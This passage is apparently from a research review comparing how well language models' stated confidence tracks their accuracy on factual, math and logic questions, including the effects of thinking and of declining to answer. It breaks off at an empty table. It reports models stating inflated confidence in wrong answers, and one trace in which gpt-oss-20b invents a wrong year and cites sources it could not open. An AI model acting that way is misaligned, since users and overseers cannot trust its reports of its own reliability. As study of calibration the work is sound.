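Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to change difficulty while keeping the task the same. A typical question gives a man who has lived to at least 25 and asks for his age at death, along with the chance that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. The allowed error is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables supply the true chance for a guess *k* and an allowed error *r*:

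$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1 - q_j(s)\bigr)$$

Here *a* is the minimum age, *s* is the person's sex, *q<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of dying at age *i* after reaching it, and *S<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of reaching age *i*. The best possible guess gives the highest *p*, and a question's difficulty is one minus that value.

With an allowed error of 1 year, the models' average stated confidence was 34% and the true chance was 10%. With an allowed error of 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%. The true chance rose by 82 points but confidence rose by only 46, so *β* in the formula above was roughly 0.56.

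The reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than the chat models did. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grows as questions get harder. The slope is near 0 if confidence fully follows difficulty and near 1 if it doesn't respond at all. It averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. A difference in accuracy can't explain this gap, because both groups guessed about equally well.

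Memorization might explain part of it. A grader model found strong signs of memorized life-table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's, but in none of GPT-4o's. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs, and on the questions where the grader found none, its ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that a model can be better calibrated without memorization, but Claude's results on the logic puzzles make it weaker evidence that reasoning caused the better calibration.

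LifeEval also resembles math more than SimpleQA does in one respect. A model can calculate from a LifeEval question how likely its guess is to be right, which it usually can't do when asked for the name of an obscure prizewinner.

### When factual questions are the easier ones

If difficulty matters this much, models should be well calibrated on easy factual questions. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 TriviaQA questions, 500 math questions from an online forum and 400 logic riddles. Before attempting each problem, the model estimated its chance of solving it. It then answered and estimated the chance that its answer was right.

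| Model | Subject | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | math | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | TriviaQA | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | math | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

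By ECE, both models were better calibrated on facts than on math or logic, both before and after answering, though for Claude the difference between facts and math after answering was small and uncertain. So models are not always worse calibrated on facts. Zeng and colleagues' SimpleQA result holds for hard factual questions but may not hold for ordinary trivia.

Facts and math rank in the opposite order on discrimination after answering. AUROC was higher on math for both models, clearly for GPT-5.4 but with overlapping margins of error for Claude. Answering also helped Claude far more on math, where its AUROC rose from chance to 0.791, than on TriviaQA. But GPT-5.4 gained about as little on math as on facts, and Claude's calibration on logic got worse after answering.

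Kale limited each output to 450 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about long reasoning. The limit may also have cut off some solutions to hard math problems, which would lower accuracy and raise ECE. Kale doesn't report accuracy for each subject, so we can't tell how much of the ECE difference accuracy explains.

Calibration was much worse on obscure facts. Three native speakers of Marathi, an Indian language, wrote 201 questions about local events for the same study. Translating TriviaQA into Marathi changed ECE only slightly, but on the local questions, ECE after answering was 0.287 for GPT-5.4 and 0.255 for Claude. AUROC was 0.579 and 0.616, respectively. Kale points out that the local questions differ from TriviaQA in other ways, but the results are consistent with models being especially overconfident about rare facts.

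Another result seems to favor the subject over difficulty, but the comparison is partly circular. Among 200 wrong answers, those with invented facts or misused theorems had the highest confidence, averaging 76% after answering, while errors of reasoning had the lowest. Accuracy can't explain the difference, since all the answers were wrong. However, an answer counted as invented only if the model stated it confidently, and the "knowledge gap" category included answers that hedged.

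Models aren't always well calibrated on math either. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), nearly all models had high accuracy and good calibration on math, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did poorly on both. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) puts questions from six domains in the same form, "name one X that satisfies Y". The math questions, which involve recognizing things like prime numbers, were harder than the questions about rivers and easier than those about award winners. Llama-3.1-70B's confidence was higher in the domains where it was more accurate.

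### ECE at equal accuracy

Some published results include a model that did about equally well on a factual test and a reasoning test. The first four rows below come from Michael and colleagues. The last three come from Yang and colleagues, who report stated confidence on TriviaQA and on the graduate science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Those three rows show results with thinking on or at high effort. Neither group made this comparison.

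| Model | Factual test | Accuracy | ECE | Reasoning test | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | SciQ | 98% | 0.04 | LSAT-AR | 95% | 0.05 |
| o3 | SciQ | 98% | 0.15 | LSAT-AR | 97% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SciQ | 98% | 0.03 | LSAT-AR | 97% | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SciQ | 97% | 0.04 | LSAT-AR | 97% | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 60% | 0.34 | GPQA | 62% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | TriviaQA | 65% | 0.29 | GPQA | 68% | 0.32 |
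| GPT-OSS-120B | TriviaQA | 79% | 0.12 | GPQA | 81% | 0.11 |

Only Qwen3-8B was much worse calibrated on factual questions. On the harder benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B had a higher ECE on AIME than on SimpleQA in the study by Zeng and colleagues, although it got few answers right on either. These comparisons are rough because LSAT-AR has only 86 usable questions, GPQA has 198 and tests knowledge as well as reasoning, and a model that gets 97% right has little room to be overconfident. Still, if factual questions in themselves raised ECE, more of the rows should show a higher ECE on them.

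### Discrimination by subject

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured AUROC for three mid-sized reasoning models on 17 tasks. They asked each question several times and compared two measures of confidence: the agreement between samples, and the model's stated confidence averaged over the samples that gave the most common answer.

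| Subject | Accuracy, one sample | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 90% | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 |
| STEM without math | 79% | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 |
| Humanities | 66% | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 |

With eight samples, math is ahead on both measures. With one sample, stated confidence discriminates slightly better in STEM than in math, mainly because the math average gives AIME, which has 60 problems and a very noisy AUROC, the same weight as tests with over 1,000 problems. Combining the two measures works best everywhere, and with two samples it gives AUROCs of 0.842 in math, 0.802 in STEM and 0.749 in the humanities.

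Del and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has focused on math, which could explain the ranking, but they did not test this. Accuracy follows the same order as eight-sample AUROC, so these averages can't separate the effect of subject from that of difficulty. The individual tasks are more useful because some have similar accuracy. In each pair below, the first task probably requires more calculation or derivation, and the second more knowledge.

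| Task | Accuracy | Stated AUROC, 1 sample | Agreement AUROC, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 71% | 0.792 | 0.835 |
| Health | 73% | 0.699 | 0.718 |
| Business | 84% | 0.792 | 0.763 |
| Economics | 82% | 0.697 | 0.726 |
| Chemistry | 87% | 0.780 | 0.781 |
| Biology | 88% | 0.724 | 0.745 |
| GPQA | 65% | 0.746 | 0.754 |
| History | 61% | 0.636 | 0.666 |

The first task has the higher AUROC in every pair, by 0.06 to 0.11 for stated confidence. Average accuracy can't explain the gap, because it is nearly equal within pairs. Business is especially informative because Del and colleagues group it with the humanities even though many of its questions involve financial calculations. But the division into calculation and knowledge is only approximate, and other pairings show a smaller gap. Philosophy has about the same accuracy as history but an AUROC of 0.717, close to that of GPQA.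 Most of these tasks are multiple-choice, and none tests recall the way SimpleQA does.

### The comparison that would separate them

The right test would give one model math and factual questions that it answers with equal accuracy, then compare its ECE and AUROC across the two subjects. No study found so far does this. Yang and colleagues match two models' accuracy on the same dataset, not one model's accuracy on two subjects, and don't report AUROC. Kale reports AUROC for math and facts but not accuracy. Del and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC but don't test short factual recall.

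Comparing tests with equal average accuracy would not fully rule out difficulty as the cause, because AUROC also depends on how much difficulty varies within a test. A model that always states its true chance of being right would have an AUROC of 0.95 on a test where that chance is 95% for half the questions and 5% for the rest. If the chances were 60% and 40%, its AUROC would be only 0.60, although it would be equally well calibrated and its accuracy would be 50% on both tests. SimpleQA's trainers selected for hard questions, which removed many that a model could answer with justified high confidence. This may account for part of the low AUROC there.

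A better design would match individual questions. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's expected accuracy on a question, *μ*, as the share of its answers that would be right if it answered repeatedly. With *μ* as the true probability, the expected Brier score on each question again splits into (*q* − *μ*)², the error in the model's confidence about its own ability, and *μ*(1 − *μ*), which comes from chance variation in its answers. If each math question is paired with a factual question that has the same *μ*, the second part is equal for both subjects, so any difference in the expected Brier score must come from the error in confidence.

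Psychologists adjust for difficulty in another way, by dividing meta-*d*′, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, by *d*′, which measures performance on the task itself. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the available information. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends this ratio for language models. But *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) points out that it is not well defined for open-ended questions, which offer no choice between two alternatives, and uses a different measure. An earlier version of that paper reported that more accurate models made poorer use of the information behind their confidence. The current version withdraws that finding because the automatic grader had treated answers of different lengths unequally. Such grading errors could especially distort a comparison of math with factual recall,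 since a number is easier to grade than a name with several spellings.

Del and colleagues already sample each question ten times, which is enough for a rough estimate of *μ*. Adding TriviaQA and SimpleQA to their tasks would supply most of the missing data.

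## What happens to confidence in factual answers when thinking is switched on

Zeng and colleagues found almost no sign that reasoning training improves discrimination between right and wrong answers on SimpleQA, but other studies found more benefit on factual questions. On ordinary trivia, reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts and usually discriminated better. On SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much less overconfident with thinking on than off, though its discrimination improved only a little. The benefit seems to come from a moderate amount of thinking, and on hard factual questions, thinking longer can raise a model's confidence in its wrong answers.

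### Reasoning models on ordinary trivia

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, which makes 36 comparisons. The researchers report that the reasoning model did better on every calibration metric in 33 of them. Their figures for expected calibration error show a fourth exception, R1-Distill-32B on a math set, so the count should probably be 32.

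Four of the six sets are multiple-choice questions from SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, split into math and other subjects. Only the other two, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test recall. NonambigQA consists of questions from Natural Questions that have one clear answer. None of the exceptions came from the two recall sets.

Every model was prompted to reason step by step, assess its confidence, and pick one of ten labels from "almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Each cell below gives the instruction-tuned model's score, then the reasoning model's.

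| Pair | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, R1-Distill | 72% → 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 52% → 49% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5, OR1-Preview | 72% → 74% | 0.129 → 0.052 | 0.769 → 0.795 | 52% → 47% | 0.297 → 0.219 | 0.720 → 0.759 |
| Qwen2.5, QwQ | 72% → 77% | 0.129 → 0.063 | 0.769 → 0.807 | 52% → 54% | 0.297 → 0.226 | 0.720 → 0.757 |
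| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 81% → 82% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 64% → 57% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | 72% → 69% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 51% → 45% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |
| Qwen3, thinking off and on | 71% → 77% | 0.207 → 0.063 | 0.650 → 0.807 | 51% → 54% | 0.403 → 0.226 | 0.572 → 0.757 |

Yang and colleagues object that this study, like others they list, compares raw calibration scores between models of different accuracy. The objection is weak for these two sets, where accuracy changed little and often fell. GLM-Z1's accuracy on NonambigQA was 7 points lower than GLM-4's, which should have made its ECE worse, but its ECE still improved.

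Some of the gains in discrimination are small. R1-Distill's AUROC on TriviaQA was only 0.013 higher than Qwen2.5's, while the standard deviation across resampled sets of questions was about 0.02. In another run, the researchers sampled R1-Distill's tokens with some randomness, as its developers recommend, instead of always taking the most likely one. Its AUROC then fell slightly below Qwen2.5's on both question sets, though its ECE was still much better.

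The Qwen3 pair should be the most informative, because it is one model with thinking off or on. But the figures for Qwen3 with thinking match QwQ's exactly on all six sets, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. A separate run, in which the models chose a label with no number attached, doesn't have this problem. In that run, thinking cut Qwen3's ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA, and raised AUROC by about 0.11 on both. These gains are large for a model whose weights did not change, although Qwen3 without thinking was the worst calibrated of the ordinary models and so had the most room to improve.

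### Confidence partway through a trace

To find out when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut finished reasoning traces off at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of their tokens, then added text that ends the thinking and starts the answer. The model had to give an answer and a confidence based only on the part of the trace that was kept.

One question was which Athenian reformer set up the Council of 500. R1-Distill correctly answered Cleisthenes at every point where its reasoning trace was cut off. Its confidence rose when Cleisthenes appeared in the trace as the council's creator, dropped when Pericles came up, and recovered once Pericles had been ruled out.

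Across many questions, the reasoning models' AUROC rose by roughly 0.005 to 0.026 with each additional tenth of the trace, and their ECE generally fell. The non-reasoning models also wrote out steps, but their calibration did not steadily improve as they wrote more. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they had written anything.

Part of the improvement only makes up for how poorly a reasoning model does without thinking. With no trace, R1-Distill had an AUROC of 0.689 on TriviaQA, well below the 0.769 of Qwen2.5 with its ordinary steps. The full trace raised R1-Distill to 0.782. Developers train reasoning models to think before they answer, so answering immediately may be unfamiliar to them. A reasoning model's gain from thinking can therefore be much larger than its advantage over an ordinary model.

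### Removing the second thoughts

The researchers then tested which parts of a trace matter. They had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill's traces and asked R1-Distill for an answer and a confidence based on the edited version. One edit removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". Another removed alternatives, corrections and backtracking, leaving only the steps that led directly to the answer. In a third test, they dropped the closing passage in which the model assesses its own confidence. R1-Distill rarely wrote such a passage unless the researchers started it.

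| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| without the confidence passage | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| none | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that alternatives and backtracking contribute most to good calibration, which is convincing for ECE but less so for discrimination. GPT-4.1 received only the part of the trace before the confidence passage, so the second row looks like the fairest baseline for its edits. Compared with that row, removing alternatives raised ECE by 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.15 on NonambigQA, but AUROC fell by only 0.03 on TriviaQA and rose slightly on NonambigQA. Considering other answers seems to have lowered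 the model's confidence in general without doing much to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident but improved its AUROC. On TriviaQA, it then stated a confidence of either 95% or 65% for almost every answer, and the 95% answers were usually right. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a later analysis of 15,282 traces from 15 models, similarly found that thinking training made models acknowledge uncertainty more often, but that these acknowledgments often did not predict whether the answer was right.

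Instruction-tuned models can also pick up this style of thinking from examples in their prompts. Yoon and colleagues added three R1-Distill traces on other TriviaQA questions to the prompts of three such models. All three improved in ECE and AUROC on both sets. GLM-4 gained the most, with ECE on TriviaQA falling from 0.150 to 0.029 and AUROC rising from 0.631 to 0.796. This is good evidence that a model can benefit from a slower, more exploratory trace without reasoning training.

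However, the baseline was a fairly weak two-turn prompt that gave most of the models worse scores than the study's main prompt did. Measured against the main prompt instead, Qwen2.5's AUROC on NonambigQA fell from 0.720 to 0.696. The baseline prompt also contained no examples, so part of the gain may come from seeing worked examples of any kind.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA

The comparison closest to a controlled experiment on hard factual questions comes from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They mainly train a small model to report its confidence honestly, but they also tested several commercial models on SimpleQA, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, once with thinking and once without. They prompted the models for a best guess and a confidence between 0 and 1. This discourages declined answers, so the two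 Sonnet scores are more likely to cover the same questions.

The ECE here is smooth ECE, which averages over nearby confidence values instead of sorting answers into bins. The last column is again an estimate of mean confidence, calculated as accuracy plus ECE.

| Model | Accuracy | Smooth ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Mean confidence (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 29.9% | 0.318 | 0.748 | 0.284 | 0.62 |
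| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 30.8% | 0.200 | 0.783 | 0.214 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 | 0.178 | 0.54 |
| GLM-4.6 | 20.6% | 0.377 | 0.739 | 0.310 | 0.58 |
| Grok-4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 | 0.327 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 | 0.436 | 1.00 |

Thinking raised Claude's accuracy on factual questions by only 0.9 points, while its ECE improved by 0.118. Higher accuracy explained most of the ECE gains on AIME, but here it could account for an improvement of at most 0.009. More than nine tenths of the improvement must therefore come from a change in confidence.

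Most of that change was a general drop in confidence, from about 62% to 51%. AUROC rose by 0.035. On the full set of 4,326 questions, a difference of this size would be unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much smaller than the AIME gains from reasoning training.

With thinking, Claude's Brier score was 0.214. A model with the same 30.8% accuracy that stated 30.8% confidence on every answer would score practically the same, 0.213. Claude's confidence does carry information about which answers are right, but its remaining overconfidence worsens the score as much as that information improves it. GPT-5 did much better, scoring 0.178 against 0.246 for a model that always stated GPT-5's accuracy.

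Thinking doesn't guarantee good calibration on facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, had the highest accuracy in the table, but it gave nearly 100% confidence for almost every answer, and its AUROC was close to chance.

Gemini's results also happen to allow the missing comparison of math and facts at equal accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that Gemini got 54.4% right on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems. Its smooth ECE there was about the same as on SimpleQA, at 0.431, but its AUROC was 0.699, compared with 0.556 on SimpleQA. This fits the idea that difficulty explains most of the gap in ECE but not the gap in discrimination. However, an AUROC from 100 problems could easily be off by 0.1, and GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, with an AUROC of 0.838 on SimpleQA and 0.706 on BeyondAIME.

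Wei and colleagues had already found in 2024 that o1-preview's agreement between samples tracked its accuracy more closely than GPT-4o's did, which hinted that reasoning might help. This is weaker evidence than the Claude comparison, because o1-preview and GPT-4o differ in more than thinking and the result doesn't concern stated confidence.

### When models think longer

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach the more negative conclusion that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five question sets, only one of which, SimpleQA, tests short factual recall.

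More reasoning improved both accuracy and ECE on average across the five sets. On GPQA's science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. SimpleQA was the exception, with a slight rise in accuracy but a much larger rise in ECE.

The researchers also separately analyzed the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. From low to high effort, ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals the mean confidence, so o3-mini became 7 points more confident in answers that stayed wrong. This harms anyone relying on those answers. But Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, and confidence in right answers may have risen just as much, in which case discrimination would not have changed.

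They also tested whether it helps to have the same model read its earlier trace in a new session and estimate the chance that the answer was right. In one example, a model had guessed with 75% confidence that Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra in 1961. The right year was 1969. When asked to find flaws, the model found that the trace relied on rough biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

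The wording of the request made a large difference on SimpleQA, where a neutral request raised average ECE and a request to find flaws lowered it. Only o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 improved when asked to find flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers at 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled. The improvement may also just be a general drop in confidence, as it was when Kaddour and colleagues told GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs.

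Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They gave the model 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and asked it to guess whether scientists had rated their confidence in each one as low, medium, high or very high. In a second test, the model guessed how strong the evidence is that a substance causes cancer.

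The model overstated the climate scientists' confidence by 6% with a thinking budget of 0 tokens and by 21% with 384 tokens. On the cancer ratings, it overstated confidence by 16% at 0 tokens and by 36% at 320. Accuracy on the climate statements started at 42%, peaked at 45% with a small budget, dropped to 36% at 768 tokens, and ended at 42%. With web search, accuracy was 88%.

These results suggest that thinking can't replace missing evidence and may lead a model to overrate the evidence it has. But Lacombe and colleagues never asked the model how likely its answer was to be right. A model could overrate the evidence for a climate claim and still report low confidence in its rating. Their study is therefore only indirect evidence about calibration on facts.

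### Where the disagreement comes from

How researchers ask for confidence explains a good deal about their results. Using the same questions and models, Yoon and colleagues tried both the ten labels and a prompt for a plain number, which is closer to what Zeng and colleagues used.

| Pair | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, R1-Distill | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.735 → 0.806 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
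| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 0.103 → 0.080 | 0.782 → 0.832 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | 0.163 → 0.133 | 0.688 → 0.841 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.647 → 0.796 |
| Qwen3, thinking off and on | 0.238 → 0.169 | 0.739 → 0.808 | 0.379 → 0.380 | 0.659 → 0.725 |

When models give their confidence as plain numbers, without labels, the reasoning models' advantage in ECE on NonambigQA disappears in three of the four pairs. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill's advantage over Qwen2.5 shrinks from 0.087 to 0.011. So the finding that reasoning models overstate their confidence less on facts depends heavily on the labels. The gains in discrimination remain in every pair, and most are larger than with labels.

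The two studies still differ, though both tested Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-32B. R1-Distill had the higher AUROC on trivia, at least with plain numbers, but Zeng and colleagues found almost no difference on SimpleQA. The most likely reason is that SimpleQA is harder. These models get about half of NonambigQA right but only 5% to 7% of SimpleQA, so on most SimpleQA questions they may recall too little for thinking to help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers more SimpleQA questions correctly, and its discrimination there did improve.

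Model scale could matter for the same reason. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models' advantage in Brier score on NonambigQA grew with model size. But size alone can't be enough, given how badly Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Developers also train their models differently, and no comparison here separates the effect of size from that of training.

Thinking length probably explains why the study by Mei and colleagues looks so negative. Their effort test compares low effort with high effort and doesn't include thinking off, so it doesn't conflict with the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thinking may help at first and then stop helping. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to keep thinking by adding "Wait," to the end of a finished trace, calibration did not reliably improve further.

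### Newer models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other models above date from 2025 or earlier. Several studies from 2026 include newer models, but these studies vary how much the model thinks or when it states its confidence.

*ConfidenceBench* reports that GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. These scores are consistent with a benefit that levels off, but the benchmark mixes several kinds of questions, so the gain may not come from the factual ones.

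*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models, including GPT-5.2, on estimating unknown quantities. The models gave ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time but did so only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning effort made no significant difference. Estimating a quantity differs from recalling a fact, but in both tasks the model often lacks the information it would need to check its answer.

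Like Kale's study, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence before and after answering. It uses 1,800 samples per subject and finds the largest gains on math.

The same study found that a model's internal activations are a better guide to whether its factual answers are correct than its stated confidence is. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict correctness from those activations. After the model had answered a factual question, the best probe had an ECE 0.17 lower than the model's stated confidence and an AUROC 0.10 higher.

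*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar result for reasoning models. Training Qwen3-14B to state the probe's estimate reduced its ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on the kind of factual questions used in training, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other factual sets. Some of the overconfidence that remains after thinking therefore arises because the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect what the network already represents, and a longer trace may do little to fix that.

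## Fewer declined answers and more hallucination

When uncertain of a fact, many reasoning models decline to answer far less often than instruction-tuned models do, so they can give more false answers even if their factual recall is no worse. This difference explains much of the extra hallucination on short factual questions, though some reasoning models also get fewer questions right. No study has yet shown that better reasoning causes the extra errors, and some newer models make fewer of them because they decline more often.

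### Guessing without forgetting

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong, and declines the other 60. After further training, it also guesses at those 60 and gets 5 of them right. Its accuracy over all 100 questions has risen from 30% to 35%, and its share of wrong answers has risen from 10% to 65%.

More generally, suppose a model starts to attempt an extra share *d* of all questions and gets a fraction *g* of these right. Then:

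$$\Delta\,\text{right} = d\,g, \qquad \Delta\,\text{wrong} = d\,(1-g)$$

When a model guesses at questions it used to decline, its shares of correct and wrong answers both rise, unless the guesses are all right or all wrong. Reporting only accuracy would show an improvement, while reporting only the share of wrong answers would make it look as if the model knew less than before.

### Declined answers in the Qwen and DeepSeek families

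Zeng and colleagues counted the declined answers on SimpleQA and FreshQA together, which have nearly 5,000 questions between them.

| Family | Instruction-tuned | Distilled | With RL on reasoning or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | – | 81 |

Qwen2.5-32B declined about half the questions, while its distilled counterpart declined fewer than 2%. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, accuracy was between 2.4% and 3.7% for the four smaller models and 11.4% for R1. The distilled 32B model therefore gave roughly 90 extra right answers and 2,300 extra wrong ones.

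Qwen2.5-32B seems to have declined the right questions. The distilled model correctly answered 17.5% of the questions that all the 32B models attempted, but only 3.7% of those that Qwen2.5-32B declined.

However, the prompt asked for a best guess and a confidence score, so a model that declined did not follow the instruction. The ideal response to an unfamiliar question was a guess with very low confidence. Assuming the models were overconfident throughout, the distilled 32B model's mean confidence was about 75% on the newly attempted questions and 82% on the shared ones, while R1's was about 49% and 66%. So R1 was less confident on the questions V3 had declined, but still far too confident.

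The drop in declined answers came with distillation, and the reinforcement learning that followed barely changed the counts. The drop doesn't depend on skipping instruction tuning. OpenThinker2-32B, distilled from an instruction-tuned model, declined only 43 questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled the same way declined 78, compared with 1,107 for its instruction-tuned counterpart.

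But not every reasoning model declines less. Zeng and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 declined more SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o did.

### How thinking effort changes willingness to answer

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long 14 reasoning models thought on SimpleQA and two other factual tests, without search. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of the questions under those instructions, so these two got a prompt that didn't mention declining.

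Longer thinking rarely improved accuracy much. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy almost didn't change. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but mainly because the smaller budget had cut their reasoning short.

The share of all SimpleQA questions answered incorrectly changed much more. It rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It fell by 4.4 points for xAI's Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for R1-Distill-14B.

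To explain these changes, Zhao and colleagues took the questions that a model answered wrongly at only one level of effort and checked whether its response at the other level was right or declined. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new errors on SimpleQA came from questions it had declined at lower effort. For Grok-3 mini, 93.1% of the errors it avoided at higher effort became declined answers, as did 88.8% for R1-Distill-14B. So extra thinking mostly changed whether these models answered, and seldom turned a wrong answer into a right one.

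One of gpt-oss-20b's traces shows how more reasoning can turn a declined answer into a hallucination. Answering the question required knowing the year in which AAAI, a scientific society, had recognized a researcher. At low reasoning effort, the model considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. It cited the man's CV and the society's website, neither of which it could open.

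Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also report that wrong answers first appeared 17% of the way through the trace at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. The high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared later in absolute terms, and the percentages don't show that the model committed to it sooner. Better evidence of confirmation bias is that, at high effort, the model repeated the wrong answer more often after it first appeared, often with more invented support.

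They also give a theoretical reason why thinking longer adds so little. For a fact that nobody could infer from the question, let *A* be the right answer, *θ* the model's weights and *T* the trace. The model produces the trace from its weights and the question alone, so the trace can't contain more information about the answer than the weights do:

$$I(A;T) \le I(A;\theta)$$

Here *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality limits what thinking can achieve, but it doesn't mean that a short trace already retrieves everything the model has stored, or that errors must rise with more thinking. The extra tokens can also lead a model to decline to answer, as they often did with Grok-3 mini. Zhao and colleagues note that some thinking can still be better than none.

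### Questions about things that don't exist

When a question has no right answer, a model's score depends on how often it declines, not on what it knows. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built more than 60,000 such cases by recombining parts of real names, producing names such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names with no match in a text collection of over two trillion tokens.

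Their hallucination rate is the share of all queries that the model does not decline. The table shows this rate for invented technical terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
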